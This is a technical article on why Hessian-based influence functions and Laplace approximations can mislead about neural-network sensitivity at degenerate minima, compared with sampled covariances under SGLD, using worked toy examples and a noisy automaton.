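# When Local Linear, Quadratic and Laplace Approximations Mislead About Model Sensitivity

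## Local approximations and the sampling methods used to check them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. A trained network's sensitivity is how much its behaviour would change if someone altered its training examples, its weights, or its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes between input and output. Researchers in AI safety and interpretability measure sensitivity to trace a behaviour to the data or components behind it, and to predict the effect of a change before making it. Most of their methods are local, meaning that they use measurements at the trained weights or in a small region around them.

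An auditor who finds that a language model gives dangerous advice in one kind of conversation may suspect a few hundred documents in the training set. The direct test is to retrain the model without those documents and see whether it still behaves this way. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, call retraining the gold standard for measuring the influence of data, but computationally prohibitive for large networks. They retrained an image classifier of about two million weights on many random subsets of its data. For the Pythia suite, a family of open language models in graded sizes, they judged that full retraining would take too much computation, and compared only the computing resources each method used. A single retraining run would not settle the auditor's question. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the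 examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models, and the auditor would need several runs with the documents and several without.

So the auditor relies instead on a forecast from the model at hand. The forecast may support a claim about sign (whether the documents make the advice more or less likely), ranking (which document matters most), size, or the absence of any effect. An error can invalidate one of these claims without invalidating another.

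### Loss, gradient and Hessian

The loss ℓᵢ(w) is a number that is large when a network with weights w does badly on example i. For a language model it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The mean loss over n examples is

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(w).

We can picture L as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location and the mean loss is its height. Training moves downhill and stops somewhere low, at the trained weights w₀.

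The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes at a point, one for each weight, and at an exact minimum all of them are zero. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change from place to place. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the landscape along a set of perpendicular directions: a large eigenvalue belongs to a steep-sided direction, a small one to a gentle direction. Gradient and Hessian are the first ingredients of the Taylor expansion, which writes the loss at a displacement u from the trained weights as

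L(w₀ + u) = L(w₀) + ∇L(w₀)·u + ½ uᵀHu + terms of third order and higher.

A linear approximation stops after the gradient term, and a quadratic approximation also includes the Hessian term. Halving u divides a second-order term by four and a third-order term by eight, so near a minimum the quadratic term dominates the higher-order terms, provided it is not zero.

The quadratic part also predicts how the minimum moves when the data change. If the change adds hΔ(w) to the loss, with h small, the minimum shifts from w₀ by approximately −hH⁻¹∇Δ, to where the added slope balances the curvature. Influence functions start from this shift. Nobody computes H⁻¹ directly for a large network, because the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries and the work of inverting a matrix grows as the cube of its width. Every practical method therefore approximates the Hessian as well as the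 loss.

### The posterior and its Gaussian approximation

A second family of methods replaces the single point w₀ with a probability distribution over weights, the posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−tL(w)) × ρ(w).

Here ρ is the prior distribution, which describes how plausible different weights are before any data are seen, and t is the inverse temperature. When the loss is a negative log-probability, setting t = n gives the posterior of Bayes' rule. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) write t as nβ, so β = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior and other values of β sharpen or soften the posterior. Weights whose mean loss is 0.01 above the minimum have a density, relative to the minimum, of about 0.37 when t is 100 and about 0.00005 when t is 1,000.

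A trained network is one point, but many other settings of the weights do nearly as well, and a distribution can include them. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) starts with the set of all weights whose loss is within some tolerance of the trained network's, then replaces the set's sharp cutoff with the exponential factor, where the inverse temperature acts as one over the tolerance. The resulting distribution describes a neighbourhood of good weights and need not match the distribution of networks that repeated training runs would produce.

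The Laplace approximation replaces L in the posterior with its quadratic approximation. The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian, here centred at w₀ with precision (inverse variance) tH plus any contribution from the prior. Along a direction with curvature λ the variance is 1/(tλ), so the Gaussian is narrower in directions of higher curvature. Elliott and Murfet show that when every eigenvalue of H is positive and t is large, the leading term of covariances under the true posterior is the Gaussian value, which shrinks as 1/t, with corrections that shrink as 1/t².

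### Flat valleys

Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its task is to return the input unchanged. Up to a constant factor, its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The loss is at its minimum everywhere on the curve ab = 1, which forms the level floor of a curved valley.

At the point (1, 1), all four entries of the Hessian equal 1, and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the valley floor, in which a increases and b decreases by the same amount. Changing each weight by 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by 0.00005, because the floor is curved and a straight step leaves it slightly. Increasing both weights by 0.1, which moves across the valley, raises the loss by 0.022, about 440 times as much. The Laplace approximation is undefined at this point because its variance along the floor would be one divided by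 zero.

A landscape of this kind is degenerate, or singular. The general picture comes from a result in geometry, the splitting lemma, which Elliott and Murfet use to separate the two parts of such a loss. Near the minimum one can choose coordinates u and v in which

L = ½ Σ λᵢuᵢ² + g(v),

apart from the constant height of the minimum, where g contains only terms of third order or higher. The Hessian fixes the first part completely and carries no information about g. The floor may be exactly level, as it is along the curve above, or it may rise slowly, as with the quartic loss in the next section.

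Neural networks have such valleys by construction. A common type of unit, the ReLU, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. Multiplying the weights into the unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, so every hidden unit supplies a direction in which the loss is flat. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, show that in feedforward ReLU networks the Hessian is degenerate at every setting of the weights that reproduces the true distribution. They conclude that the Laplace approximation applies only to regular models, which lack this degeneracy, and that deep networks are not regular.

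The theorem does not imply that every Hessian-based forecast is wrong. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the network's function unchanged, so the loss on every example stays the same. An added loss has no gradient along such a direction and the measured behaviour does not vary along it, so the first-order forecast can safely omit it. Problems arise in directions where the mean loss hardly rises but the loss on particular examples changes considerably, because increases on some examples offset decreases on others. Elliott and Murfet's formula for the regular case divides each direction's contribution by its curvature, so the result is dominated by those of these directions with the least curvature, where the quadratic approximation is also least reliable.

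### Damping and the localized posterior

Practitioners who need to invert a degenerate Hessian add a multiple of the identity matrix to it and invert H + δI instead. This is damping. It lifts a zero eigenvalue to δ, and it lifts slightly negative ones above zero if δ is large enough. Negative eigenvalues do occur, since training usually stops short of an exact minimum. The matrix H + δI is also the exact Hessian of a different loss,

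L(w) + (δ/2)‖w − w₀‖²,

in which a spring ties the weights to their trained values. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, read damping in this way, as a penalty on moving far from the trained network.

The sampling literature attaches the same spring to the posterior. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, wanted to study the surroundings of one trained network without wandering into other valleys. A hard boundary around w₀ would be awkward to sample within, so they used a Gaussian prior with precision γ centred on w₀. The outcome is the localized posterior:

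p(w) ∝ exp(−tL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²).

Dividing the exponent by −t gives L(w) + (γ/2t)‖w − w₀‖², which is the damped loss with δ = γ/t. As Kreer and colleagues point out, the two fields add the same quadratic penalty. The damped method then drops the terms of L beyond second order, while the localized posterior keeps all of L. When the strengths are matched, with δ = γ/t, any difference between the two results therefore comes from the higher-order terms and sampler error. If the strengths are not matched, the difference also includes the effect of the unequal penalties.

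Along a straight, level valley floor, the spring alone sets the width of the localized posterior. If the analyst chooses γ = 100, the standard deviation in that direction is 0.1, whatever the data. Adam and colleagues report that their results depend on γ, and Kreer and colleagues concede that nobody has a rigorous rule for choosing β or γ, although both help define the distribution being studied.

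### Drawing samples with SGLD

No formula gives averages under the localized posterior of a real network, so researchers estimate them from samples. The usual tool is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. It starts at w₀ and repeats one update:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − (ε/2) [ t gₖ + γ(wₖ − w₀) ] + √ε ηₖ.

Here wₖ is the current setting of the weights and ε is the step size. The vector gₖ is the average gradient of the loss over a minibatch, a small random selection of training examples, and is used in place of the gradient over the full data. The inverse temperature t scales the pull towards lower loss, and γ scales the pull back towards the trained weights. The last term adds noise through ηₖ, a new vector of independent draws from a standard normal distribution at each step. Without the noise and the γ term, the update would be an ordinary training step.

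The balance between pull and noise in SGLD comes from physics. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, derive SGLD from the Langevin diffusion, a continuous random motion whose stationary distribution is the posterior under fairly mild conditions. Unlike the diffusion, SGLD moves in finite steps and uses minibatch gradients.

A quadratic loss shows what finite steps do. Along a direction with curvature λ the total precision of the localized posterior is P = tλ + γ. With exact gradients, each update multiplies the distance from w₀ by 1 − εP/2 and adds noise of variance ε, and the samples settle at a variance of

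(1/P) / (1 − εP/4)

where the correct value is 1/P. Suppose ε is 0.0001. In a steep direction with P = 10,000 the variance comes out a third too large. In a gentle direction with P = 100 it is almost exactly right, but the effect of the starting point fades with a time constant of about 200 steps, against one or two steps in the steep direction. Raising the step size to speed things up soon fails, because above ε = 4/P the motion in the steep direction grows without limit. The steepest direction thus caps the step size and the gentlest one sets the waiting time. One response is to adapt the step size to each weight separately, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) does with a variant known as preconditioned SGLD.

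Because the walk begins at w₀, the lowest point around, its first stretch is not typical of the posterior. Researchers discard this stretch, the burn-in. They also run several independent walks, or chains, since one chain may linger in a corner of the region. Suppose that C chains supply T draws each after burn-in, N = CT in all. At every draw the researcher records the loss on training example i and the quantity of interest φ, which might be the loss on the dangerous answer. The sample covariance is then

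(1/(N − 1)) Σ (ℓᵢ − mean of ℓᵢ)(φ − mean of φ),

with the sum running over all the draws. It carries statistical noise. Between two unrelated quantities, N independent draws typically show a correlation of about 1/√N in one direction or the other. Kreer and colleagues used 2,000 draws in their timing comparison, which puts the noise at about 0.02 or more, since successive draws from one chain resemble each other and count for less than independent ones. A true correlation below that level looks the same as none, which matters to an auditor who wants to report that a document had no effect.

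Hitchcock and Hoogland survey the proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution and find that most assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. Degenerate losses tend to break that limit, so the proofs often do not apply to them. In a deep linear network, which is a stack of N matrix multiplications, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, and once the gradient grows faster than linearly, a fixed-step walk without minibatches can diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland still argue that SGLD recovers useful information close to a minimum, and they test this by measurement. The section on effective parameters gives their results.

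### The response of an average is a covariance

Samples from the unchanged posterior also contain the answer to a question about change. Let the loss become L + hΔ, where Δ is some function of the weights and h says how much of it to add. Write the posterior average of φ under the changed loss as N(h)/Z(h), with

N(h) = ∫ φ exp(−t(L + hΔ)) ρ dw and Z(h) = ∫ exp(−t(L + hΔ)) ρ dw.

Differentiating either integral brings down a factor −tΔ. At h = 0, therefore, N′/Z = −tE[φΔ] and Z′/Z = −tE[Δ], where E denotes an average under the unchanged posterior. The quotient rule gives

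d/dh E[φ] = N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z) = −t (E[φΔ] − E[φ]E[Δ]) = −t Cov(φ, Δ).

The derivative of the posterior average of a quantity φ under a change in the loss is −t times the covariance between φ and that change, taken under the unchanged posterior. For instance, giving a training example more weight lowers the posterior density where the loss on that example is high. If φ also tends to be high there, its average falls.

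These lines do not involve a Hessian. The identity holds for both degenerate and regular losses and for any t, as long as the integrals are well behaved. The result is old, and physicists know it as the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) trace related results in robust and Bayesian statistics. They also prove that, even for singular models, the covariance computed from a finite dataset converges to the covariance for the whole data distribution as the data grow and β falls slowly enough. The proof applies to exact posterior averages and does not address the bias of SGLD.

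Two special cases recur. The first increases the weight of one training example, so Δ = ℓᵢ/n and the response is −β Cov(φ, ℓᵢ). With β = 1, this is the Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues. The second shifts the training distribution towards another one, so Δ is the difference between the mean losses on the two distributions and the response is a susceptibility. Elliott and Murfet divide the susceptibility by t and others do not, so sizes from different papers can differ by a constant factor even where signs and rankings agree.

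### A check on the simplest loss

Every method gives a closed-form answer on the loss L(w) = λw²/2, which has a single weight and its minimum at zero. We tilt the loss by adding hΔ, where Δ = gw, and measure how fast the weight itself responds to h, so φ = w. The minimum of λw²/2 + hgw is at −hg/λ, so the true rate is −g/λ. The table compares the methods with this rate for λ = 4, g = 2 and t = 100. Only the last two rows include a spring, and the SGLD row assumes exact gradients and an unlimited number of draws.

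| Method | Rate of response | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum of the changed loss | −g/λ | −0.50 |
| Gradient and inverse Hessian | −g/λ | −0.50 |
| Mean of the Laplace Gaussian, refitted after the change | −g/λ | −0.50 |
| −t × exact covariance, with Cov(w, gw) = g/(tλ) | −g/λ | −0.50 |
| −t × covariance from SGLD, step size 0.001 | −(g/λ)/(1 − ελt/4) | −0.56 |
| Damped inverse Hessian, δ = 1 | −g/(λ + δ) | −0.40 |
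| −t × covariance under the localized posterior, γ = 100 | −tg/(tλ + γ) | −0.40 |

The first four estimates agree because the loss is exactly quadratic. SGLD with a coarse step overshoots by a ninth. The last two agree with each other because γ/t = δ, and both differ from −0.50 because a quadratic penalty now restrains the weight. With one weight, the penalty shrinks the estimated effect without changing its sign. With more weights, it can also change how documents rank. Suppose one document has slope 2 along a direction of curvature 4, another has slope 0.1 along a direction of curvature 0.1, and φ responds equally to both directions. The effects are 0.5 and 1.0 in size without damping, but 0.4 and 0.09 with δ = 1, so damping makes the first document rank above the second.

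### Three sources of disagreement

The same loss is enough to distinguish the ways a forecast can differ from a reference. If we replace the tilt with extra curvature, Δ = w²/2, and take φ = w², the posterior average of w² is 1/(t(λ + h)), which is 0.0025 at h = 0. The covariance identity gives the exact derivative there, −1/(tλ²). For a substantial change, h = 8, the true average falls to about 0.0008, but the linear forecast is −0.0025, which is impossible for the average of a square.

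This is *extrapolation error*, which comes from applying a correct rate of response to too large a change. *Derivative error* is a wrong estimate of the rate itself. The SGLD row of the table is one example, and a Laplace approximation at a degenerate minimum can produce another. Repeating the comparison with smaller and smaller changes distinguishes the two kinds of error, because extrapolation error shrinks relative to the true effect and derivative error does not.

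*Target mismatch* is a disagreement between methods that estimate different quantities, each perhaps correctly. For example, increasing the curvature λ of the loss λw²/2 leaves its minimum at zero, so the value of w² at the trained weight does not change, but the posterior average of w² falls. A gradient taken at the minimum correctly gives a sensitivity of zero, while a covariance correctly gives −1/(tλ²). Using a smaller change in λ or computing each result more accurately will not remove the disagreement.

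Bae and colleagues make a similar distinction when comparing influence functions with retraining. They split the discrepancy into five parts and reserve the word "error" for two of them, the linear forecast and the approximate solution of the equations involving the Hessian. They call the other three "gaps". The first arises because retraining may start from random weights, while the estimate concerns the minimum nearest the current weights. The second arises because damping adds a penalty for moving away from the current weights. The third arises if the original training stopped early, since part of the change from retraining then comes from training for longer. In the terms used here, the gaps are target mismatch, the linear forecast causes extrapolation error and the approximate solution causes derivative error. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to choose data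 for steering a model's activations, also interprets damping, originally a numerical fix, as giving the exact influence for a different objective.

Researchers can check a local forecast against four kinds of reference: exact calculation, sampling, retraining and direct intervention. Exact calculation, by algebra or numerical integration, is conclusive but feasible only for small or specially structured models. Sampling works on networks with billions of weights and reflects the whole shape of the loss near w₀, but it has the biases described above. Retraining comes closest to answering the auditor's question. However, it combines all three kinds of disagreement in one number, so a poor match with retraining does not by itself show that the Hessian is wrong. In a direct intervention, the researcher sets a weight or an activation to a chosen value and runs the network again. The result is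 exact for that intervention and takes little compute, but it describes only the existing network, not what training on other data would have produced.

A sampled susceptibility does not require the Hessian, but it is still a slope at h = 0, so multiplying it by the size of a planned change gives a linear forecast, just as with a gradient. Elliott and Murfet, who use susceptibilities to choose new weights for training examples, state that the approximation is valid only for small changes and treat the strength of the change as a setting to tune. In the example above, a perfect sampler with unlimited draws would still give a forecast of −0.0025. Under a localized posterior, it would also still describe networks near w₀, even if a fresh training run would end elsewhere. Replacing a Hessian with a sampled covariance can therefore correct derivative error, but not extrapolation error or the error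 that arises when retraining ends away from w₀. Sampling again under the changed loss corrects extrapolation error, but it requires a new set of chains for every change the auditor wants to consider.

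## Small losses that can be solved exactly

The loss L(w) = w⁴ has one weight and one minimum, at w = 0, where the loss, its gradient and its Hessian are all zero. Its quadratic approximation there is therefore zero everywhere, even though the loss rises on either side of the minimum and so the data do constrain the weight. Posterior averages under this loss reduce to one-dimensional integrals, so comparisons have no sampler error or retraining noise.

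### A quartic minimum

At t = 10,000 the posterior is proportional to exp(−10,000w⁴). Substituting w = x/t^(1/4) turns the exponent into −x⁴, which no longer contains t, and the variance follows:

Var(w) = (1/√t) × Γ(3/4)/Γ(1/4) = 0.338/√t.

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The variance at t = 10,000 is 0.00338, a standard deviation of 0.058.

The Laplace approximation is undefined here without a spring, because H = 0 and the precision tH + γ is then zero. With γ = 1 the precision is 1, so the Gaussian has variance 1, about 296 times the true posterior variance. The spring barely changes the true posterior, lowering its variance from 0.00338 to 0.00337. More data would increase the ratio, because the true variance shrinks as t grows while the Gaussian's stays at 1.

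We can also compare t times the mean loss, which the next section uses to measure effective parameters. The derivative of w·exp(−tw⁴) integrates to zero over the whole line, so 1 − 4tE[w⁴] = 0 and t × mean loss is exactly 1/4. For a quadratic loss the same argument gives 1/2. Under the Gaussian of variance 1, the average of w⁴ is 3, so t × mean loss is 30,000 when t = 10,000. Averaging the quadratic approximation instead of the loss itself gives zero.

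### When agreement comes from the spring

Strengthening the spring removes the discrepancy. The table repeats both calculations at t = 10,000 for four values of γ, and the exact columns include the spring.

| γ | Exact variance | Gaussian variance | Exact t × mean loss | Gaussian t × mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00337 | 1 | 0.249 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.00279 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.00091 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.03 |
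| 10,000 | 0.0000999 | 0.0001 | 0.000299 | 0.0003 |

At γ = 10,000 the Gaussian variance is accurate to about one part in 800, even though the loss has not changed and its Hessian is still zero. The spring now holds the weight within about 0.01 of the minimum, where tw⁴ is only 0.0001, so both the Gaussian and exact variances depend almost entirely on the spring. Neither shows that t × mean loss is 1/4 when the weight can move freely.

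For a strong spring, the Gaussian overstates the variance by a fraction of about 12t/γ², so the error depends on the size of γ relative to √t. A γ large enough to make the Gaussian accurate at one t can therefore be too small at a larger t. If γ stays at 10,000 but t rises to 100 million, the Gaussian variance is 3.6 times too large, the same ratio as in the γ = 100 row.

Agreement between a sampler and a damped inverse Hessian on a network does not show that degeneracy is harmless there, because the two methods also agree on the quartic loss at γ = 10,000. Comparing them at several values of γ is more informative. If the sampled variance in some direction falls in proportion to 1/γ, the spring is determining that variance. A strong spring is still a legitimate choice for studying a very small neighbourhood of the trained weights, but agreement there is no evidence about a wider neighbourhood.

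### Tilting the quartic loss

Changing the loss to w⁴ − hw pulls the weight's posterior mean to the right. The change per unit of h is Δ = −w, so the covariance identity gives a response of t × Var(w) = 33.8 per unit of h, which predicts a shift of 0.338 for h = 0.01. The Laplace approximation with γ = 1 gives a response of t × 1 = 10,000 and predicts a shift of 100. The damped inverse Hessian gives the same prediction, since δ = γ/t = 0.0001 and 1/δ = 10,000. Numerical integration gives a true mean of 0.132 at h = 0.01.

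The minimum of the tilted loss lies where 4w³ = h, so

w = (h/4)^(1/3),

which is 0.136 at h = 0.01. Under this cube-root law a tilt 1,000 times stronger moves the minimum only ten times as far, and the slope at h = 0 is infinite. The posterior mean has a finite slope because the posterior has a width. In general the mean equals t^(−1/4) × F(t^(3/4)h), where F(s) is close to 0.338s for small s and close to (s/4)^(1/3) for large s. At t = 10,000 the two forms cross near h = 0.0025, so the tilt of 0.01 already lies on the cube-root side.

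| h | True mean | Exact susceptibility × h | Damped Laplace × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00338 | 0.00338 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0324 | 0.0338 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.132 | 0.338 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.292 | 3.38 | 1,000 |

The second and third columns omit the spring; including it would lower their values by about 0.2 per cent at most. In the top row, the exact susceptibility is correct and the damped Laplace forecast is 296 times too large. This is derivative error, because shrinking h further would not reduce it. At h = 0.01, the exact susceptibility is 2.6 times too large, entirely because of extrapolation error. The damped forecast contains both errors, which multiply to a factor of about 760.

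These labels assume that the target is the posterior mean. If the target is instead the minimum of the damped loss w⁴ + (δ/2)w² − hw, then 10,000 is exactly the right slope at h = 0, and the difference between 10,000 and 33.8 is target mismatch. The forecast of 100 is still wrong, but only because of extrapolation. The damping term outweighs the quartic term only while w is well below 0.005, and a tilt h of less than a millionth is enough to move w out of that range.

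A Gaussian refitted after the tilt has a mean of 0.136, which is within 3 per cent of the exact value. The curvature at the new minimum is no longer zero but 12w² = 0.22.

### An invertible Hessian with a cubic term

Some effects vanish from the Gaussian even when the Hessian is invertible. Elliott and Murfet work through the loss

L(x) = (λ/2)x² + (α/6)x³ + (κ/24)x⁴,

with λ and κ positive and α small enough to leave a single minimum at zero. They find that the covariance of x² and x is −2α/(λ³t²), plus terms that shrink as 1/t³. A Gaussian centred at zero is symmetric, so it gives zero for this covariance at every t.

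The covariance of x² and x is the average of x³ minus the product of the averages of x² and x. The cubic term makes the loss steeper on one side of its minimum. To leading order, this moves the posterior mean to −α/(2λ²t) and makes the average of x³ equal to −5α/(2λ³t²). The average of x² is 1/(λt), so the product is −α/(2λ³t²) and the covariance is −2α/(λ³t²).

Multiplying the covariance by −t gives the rate at which the posterior mean of x moves with h when hx² is added to the loss, which is 2α/(λ³t). The extra curvature narrows the posterior, so its asymmetry shifts the mean less far from the minimum. An influence function and a refitted Gaussian both give a response of zero because the minimum doesn't move. This is another case of target mismatch, since zero is correct for the minimum but not for the posterior mean.

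The effect is small, though, and shrinks as t grows. The correlation between x² and x is about −1.4α/√(λ³t), so with α = λ = 1 it is −0.14 at t = 100 and −0.014 at t = 10,000. A sample of 2,000 draws would be enough to detect the first correlation but probably not the second. At a quartic minimum, by contrast, the Gaussian's error grows with t. The section on small language models covers the general formula for the cubic term.

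### A noisy automaton

The flat direction in these examples has no meaning beyond its algebra, but Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, constructed a case in which it corresponds to a specific fault in a program. They study Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules while reading and writing symbols on a tape. They make the rules probabilistic, so a program becomes a point in a continuous space of weights, with a loss landscape around it. In an appendix, they look for the simplest thing that susceptibilities detect and the Hessian does not.

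This example uses an automaton with two states, reject and accept, and one uncertain rule. It starts in reject and runs for exactly T steps. Its input is a string of between one and T copies of the letter A, and it reads blanks after the string ends. The correct final state is always accept. When the machine reads an A in reject, it should move to accept, but with probability w it stays in reject. A blank read in reject always moves it to accept, and it never leaves accept. The correct program has w = 0.

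The error probabilities follow by inspection. A string shorter than T leaves at least one blank to read, and that blank corrects any earlier failure, so its error probability is exactly zero. The string of length T has no blank after it. The machine ends in the wrong state only if the rule fails at all T steps, which happens with probability wᵀ. Snikkers and colleagues define the loss as the average squared error probability, so if the longest string makes up a share q of the data,

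L(w) = q·w^(2T).

The second derivative is 2T(2T − 1)q·w^(2T−2). At the correct program, it equals 2q when T = 1, so the model is regular, but it is zero when T is 2 or more. In that case a single failure never changes the output, so the error probability has no linear term in w and its square has no quadratic term. With T = 2 and both strings equally common, the loss is w⁴/2, half the quartic loss above. As T grows, the program tolerates more failures and the loss becomes flatter around its minimum.

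The susceptibilities describe how the posterior average of the loss responds when one string gains weight at the expense of the rest. For a short string, whose own loss is zero, the change in the loss is Δ = −L. For the longest string it is Δ = L(1 − q)/q. Either way the covariance is a multiple of the variance of L, which is 1/(2Tt²) to leading order under a uniform prior. In Snikkers and colleagues' convention, which divides the response by t, the susceptibilities are therefore

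+1/(2Tt²) for every string shorter than T, and −(1 − q)/(2Tqt²) for the string of length T.

With T = 3 and equal shares, multiplying by t² gives +1/6, +1/6 and −1/3. The negative value belongs to the longest string, the only input that exposes the fault. Giving that string more weight increases the loss from failures, so the posterior narrows around w = 0 and the average loss falls. Giving more weight to a short string takes weight from the longest one, so the posterior widens. The short strings all have the same value because the number of blanks after the first makes no difference. An influence function would give zero for all three strings, whatever the damping, because each one's loss has zero gradient at w = 0.

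Every Δ is a fixed multiple of L, so any distribution that spreads w over a range of values gives the same signs and the same ratios between strings. The posterior's shape affects only the common factor 1/(2Tt²). Even a badly calibrated sampler would recover these signs and ratios, provided that it evaluates the actual losses away from w = 0 rather than quadratic approximations.

Snikkers and colleagues then add four more weights, each the probability that the machine writes the wrong symbol in one of four situations. These weights have no effect on the output because the machine always moves right and never rereads what it has written. The Hessian is now a five-by-five matrix of zeros, so it can't be used to distinguish the transition weight, along which the loss rises slowly, from the write weights, along which it never rises. The susceptibilities for the transition weight keep the signs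 above, while those for the write weights are zero for every input. This is because the quantity observed for each weight is the loss with the other weights held at their correct values, which is always zero for a write weight.

For larger automata the same researchers had to sample, and their calibration gives reason for caution about samplers. On one automaton, they compared their Langevin-type sampler with a more computationally intensive standard method, using a similarity score where 1 means perfect agreement. The score was at least 0.988 when the localizing prior's parameter α was 1, but fell to 0.82 at α = 0.1 and 0.49 at α = 0.01. Their main runs, on 38,019 automata, used α = 0.01. They regard the check as informative only at α = 1, because for smaller α the prior density becomes infinite at the edges of the weight space, where the standard method works poorly.

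### What is proved about convergence

Schillings, Sprungk and Wacker (2019), in *On the Convergence of the Laplace Approximation and Noise-Level-Robustness*, give a theorem for the regular case and a condition for the singular one, with the number of observations n in place of t. They measure the difference between two distributions by the Hellinger distance, which is zero when the distributions are identical and √2 when they do not overlap. If the Hessian remains positive definite as n grows, and some smoothness and tail conditions hold, the distance between the posterior and its Laplace approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

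When the Hessian of the loss is singular, the prior can still make the Gaussian well defined, just as the spring does. As n grows, the true posterior concentrates on the set of minima, while the Gaussian concentrates on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the trained weights along which the Hessian gives zero curvature. The Gaussian can converge to the posterior only if these two sets are the same. The quartic loss fails this condition because its only minimum is a point, but its Hessian gives zero curvature along the whole line.

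Schillings and colleagues illustrate a second kind of failure with the loss (x₂ − x₁²)² and a standard normal prior, equivalent to a spring with γ = 1 at the origin. The posterior concentrates around the parabola x₂ = x₁² while the Laplace approximation concentrates around the line x₂ = 0, and the distance they computed between the two does not go to zero. In another of their examples, the loss depends only on x₂ − x₁, so the minima form a straight line, and the Laplace approximation converges after a brief initial rise in the distance. They prove more generally that the 1/√n rate holds even with a singular Hessian if the prior is Gaussian and the loss depends only on the weights' position within some linear subspace, where it has a single nondegenerate minimum.

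The valley ab = 1 from the previous section and the valleys that rescaling a ReLU unit creates do not meet that condition because they are curved. The approximation can therefore fail even though the loss is constant along the valley floor. The error resembles the one in the quartic case, since moving along the tangent at (1, 1), to (1 + s, 1 − s), raises the loss ½(ab − 1)² by s⁴/2. With t = 10,000 and γ = 1, the Gaussian spreads far along this tangent and gives t × mean loss of about 3,750, while the true value is close to 1/2.

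Other theorems identify the distribution that the posterior does approach. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (Bras, 2021) treats a single isolated minimum where the Hessian is singular. In a direction where the loss first rises at order 2j, the posterior's width shrinks as t^(−1/(2j)), and the rescaled weights approach a density proportional to exp(−g), where g is a polynomial built from the higher derivatives. For the loss u²/2 + v⁴, the posterior is Gaussian in u, with width proportional to t^(−1/2). In v, its width is proportional to t^(−1/4), and the rescaled variable x = t^(1/4)v has density proportional to exp(−x⁴). The proof assumes that g grows in every direction and, from order 10 upwards, that certain mixed derivatives vanish.

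Where the minima form a smooth curve or surface, the limit distribution is spread along it. *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes how the curvature across the surface sets the density at each point, with an error that shrinks as 1/√t when measured by how far probability has to move. *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures* (2021) also bounds the distance to such a limit. On the valley ab = 1, the curvature across the floor is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½). The valley is narrower at the second point, so under a uniform prior the posterior density per unit length there is about 0.69 times the density at (1, 1). This calculation needs second derivatives all along the valley, while the Laplace approximation takes them at one point.

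Neural networks can have minima that are neither isolated points nor smooth surfaces. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, use a result of Sumio Watanabe that also covers these cases. In each region, a change of coordinates from algebraic geometry turns the excess loss into a product of even powers of the new coordinates. The posterior then becomes a mixture of explicit densities that are generally not Gaussian. They plot the posterior of a two-weight model that predicts y as a·tanh(bx). When the true a or b is zero, the minima form two crossing lines. The posterior is still far from Gaussian at 5,000 observations even when both true weights are nonzero and the minima do not cross.

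## Counting a network's effective parameters

For the quartic loss in the previous section, t times the mean loss was 1/4, compared with 1/2 for a quadratic loss. Both numbers are values of the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how many weights the data effectively determine near a given minimum. Mathematicians know the exact LLC for certain networks with as many as 100 million weights, so researchers can check both a count of Hessian eigenvalues and a sampled estimate against it, which is rarely possible at that size.

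### How the volume of low-loss weights shrinks

Draw a small ball around a minimum w*, and let V(τ) be the volume of the weights inside it whose loss is within τ of the minimum. As τ goes to zero,

V(τ) ≈ c τ^λ (log 1/τ)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, often 1. (Earlier sections used λ for a curvature. In this one a curvature is μ.)

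For the loss w², the condition w² < τ allows an interval of length 2√τ, so λ = 1/2. For w⁴, the interval has length 2τ^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. Contributions from separate weights add, so a regular minimum in d weights has λ = d/2. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that in a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and often strictly less.

Lau and colleagues interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a good set of weights each time the tolerance τ is halved, once τ is small. They also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, although it can change curvatures. For example, measuring a weight in units ten times larger multiplies its curvature by 100.

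### The free energy and the estimator

The free energy of a neighbourhood is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised posterior probability:

F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) ρ(w) dw,

with the integral running over the ball around w*. For large n it is approximately

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

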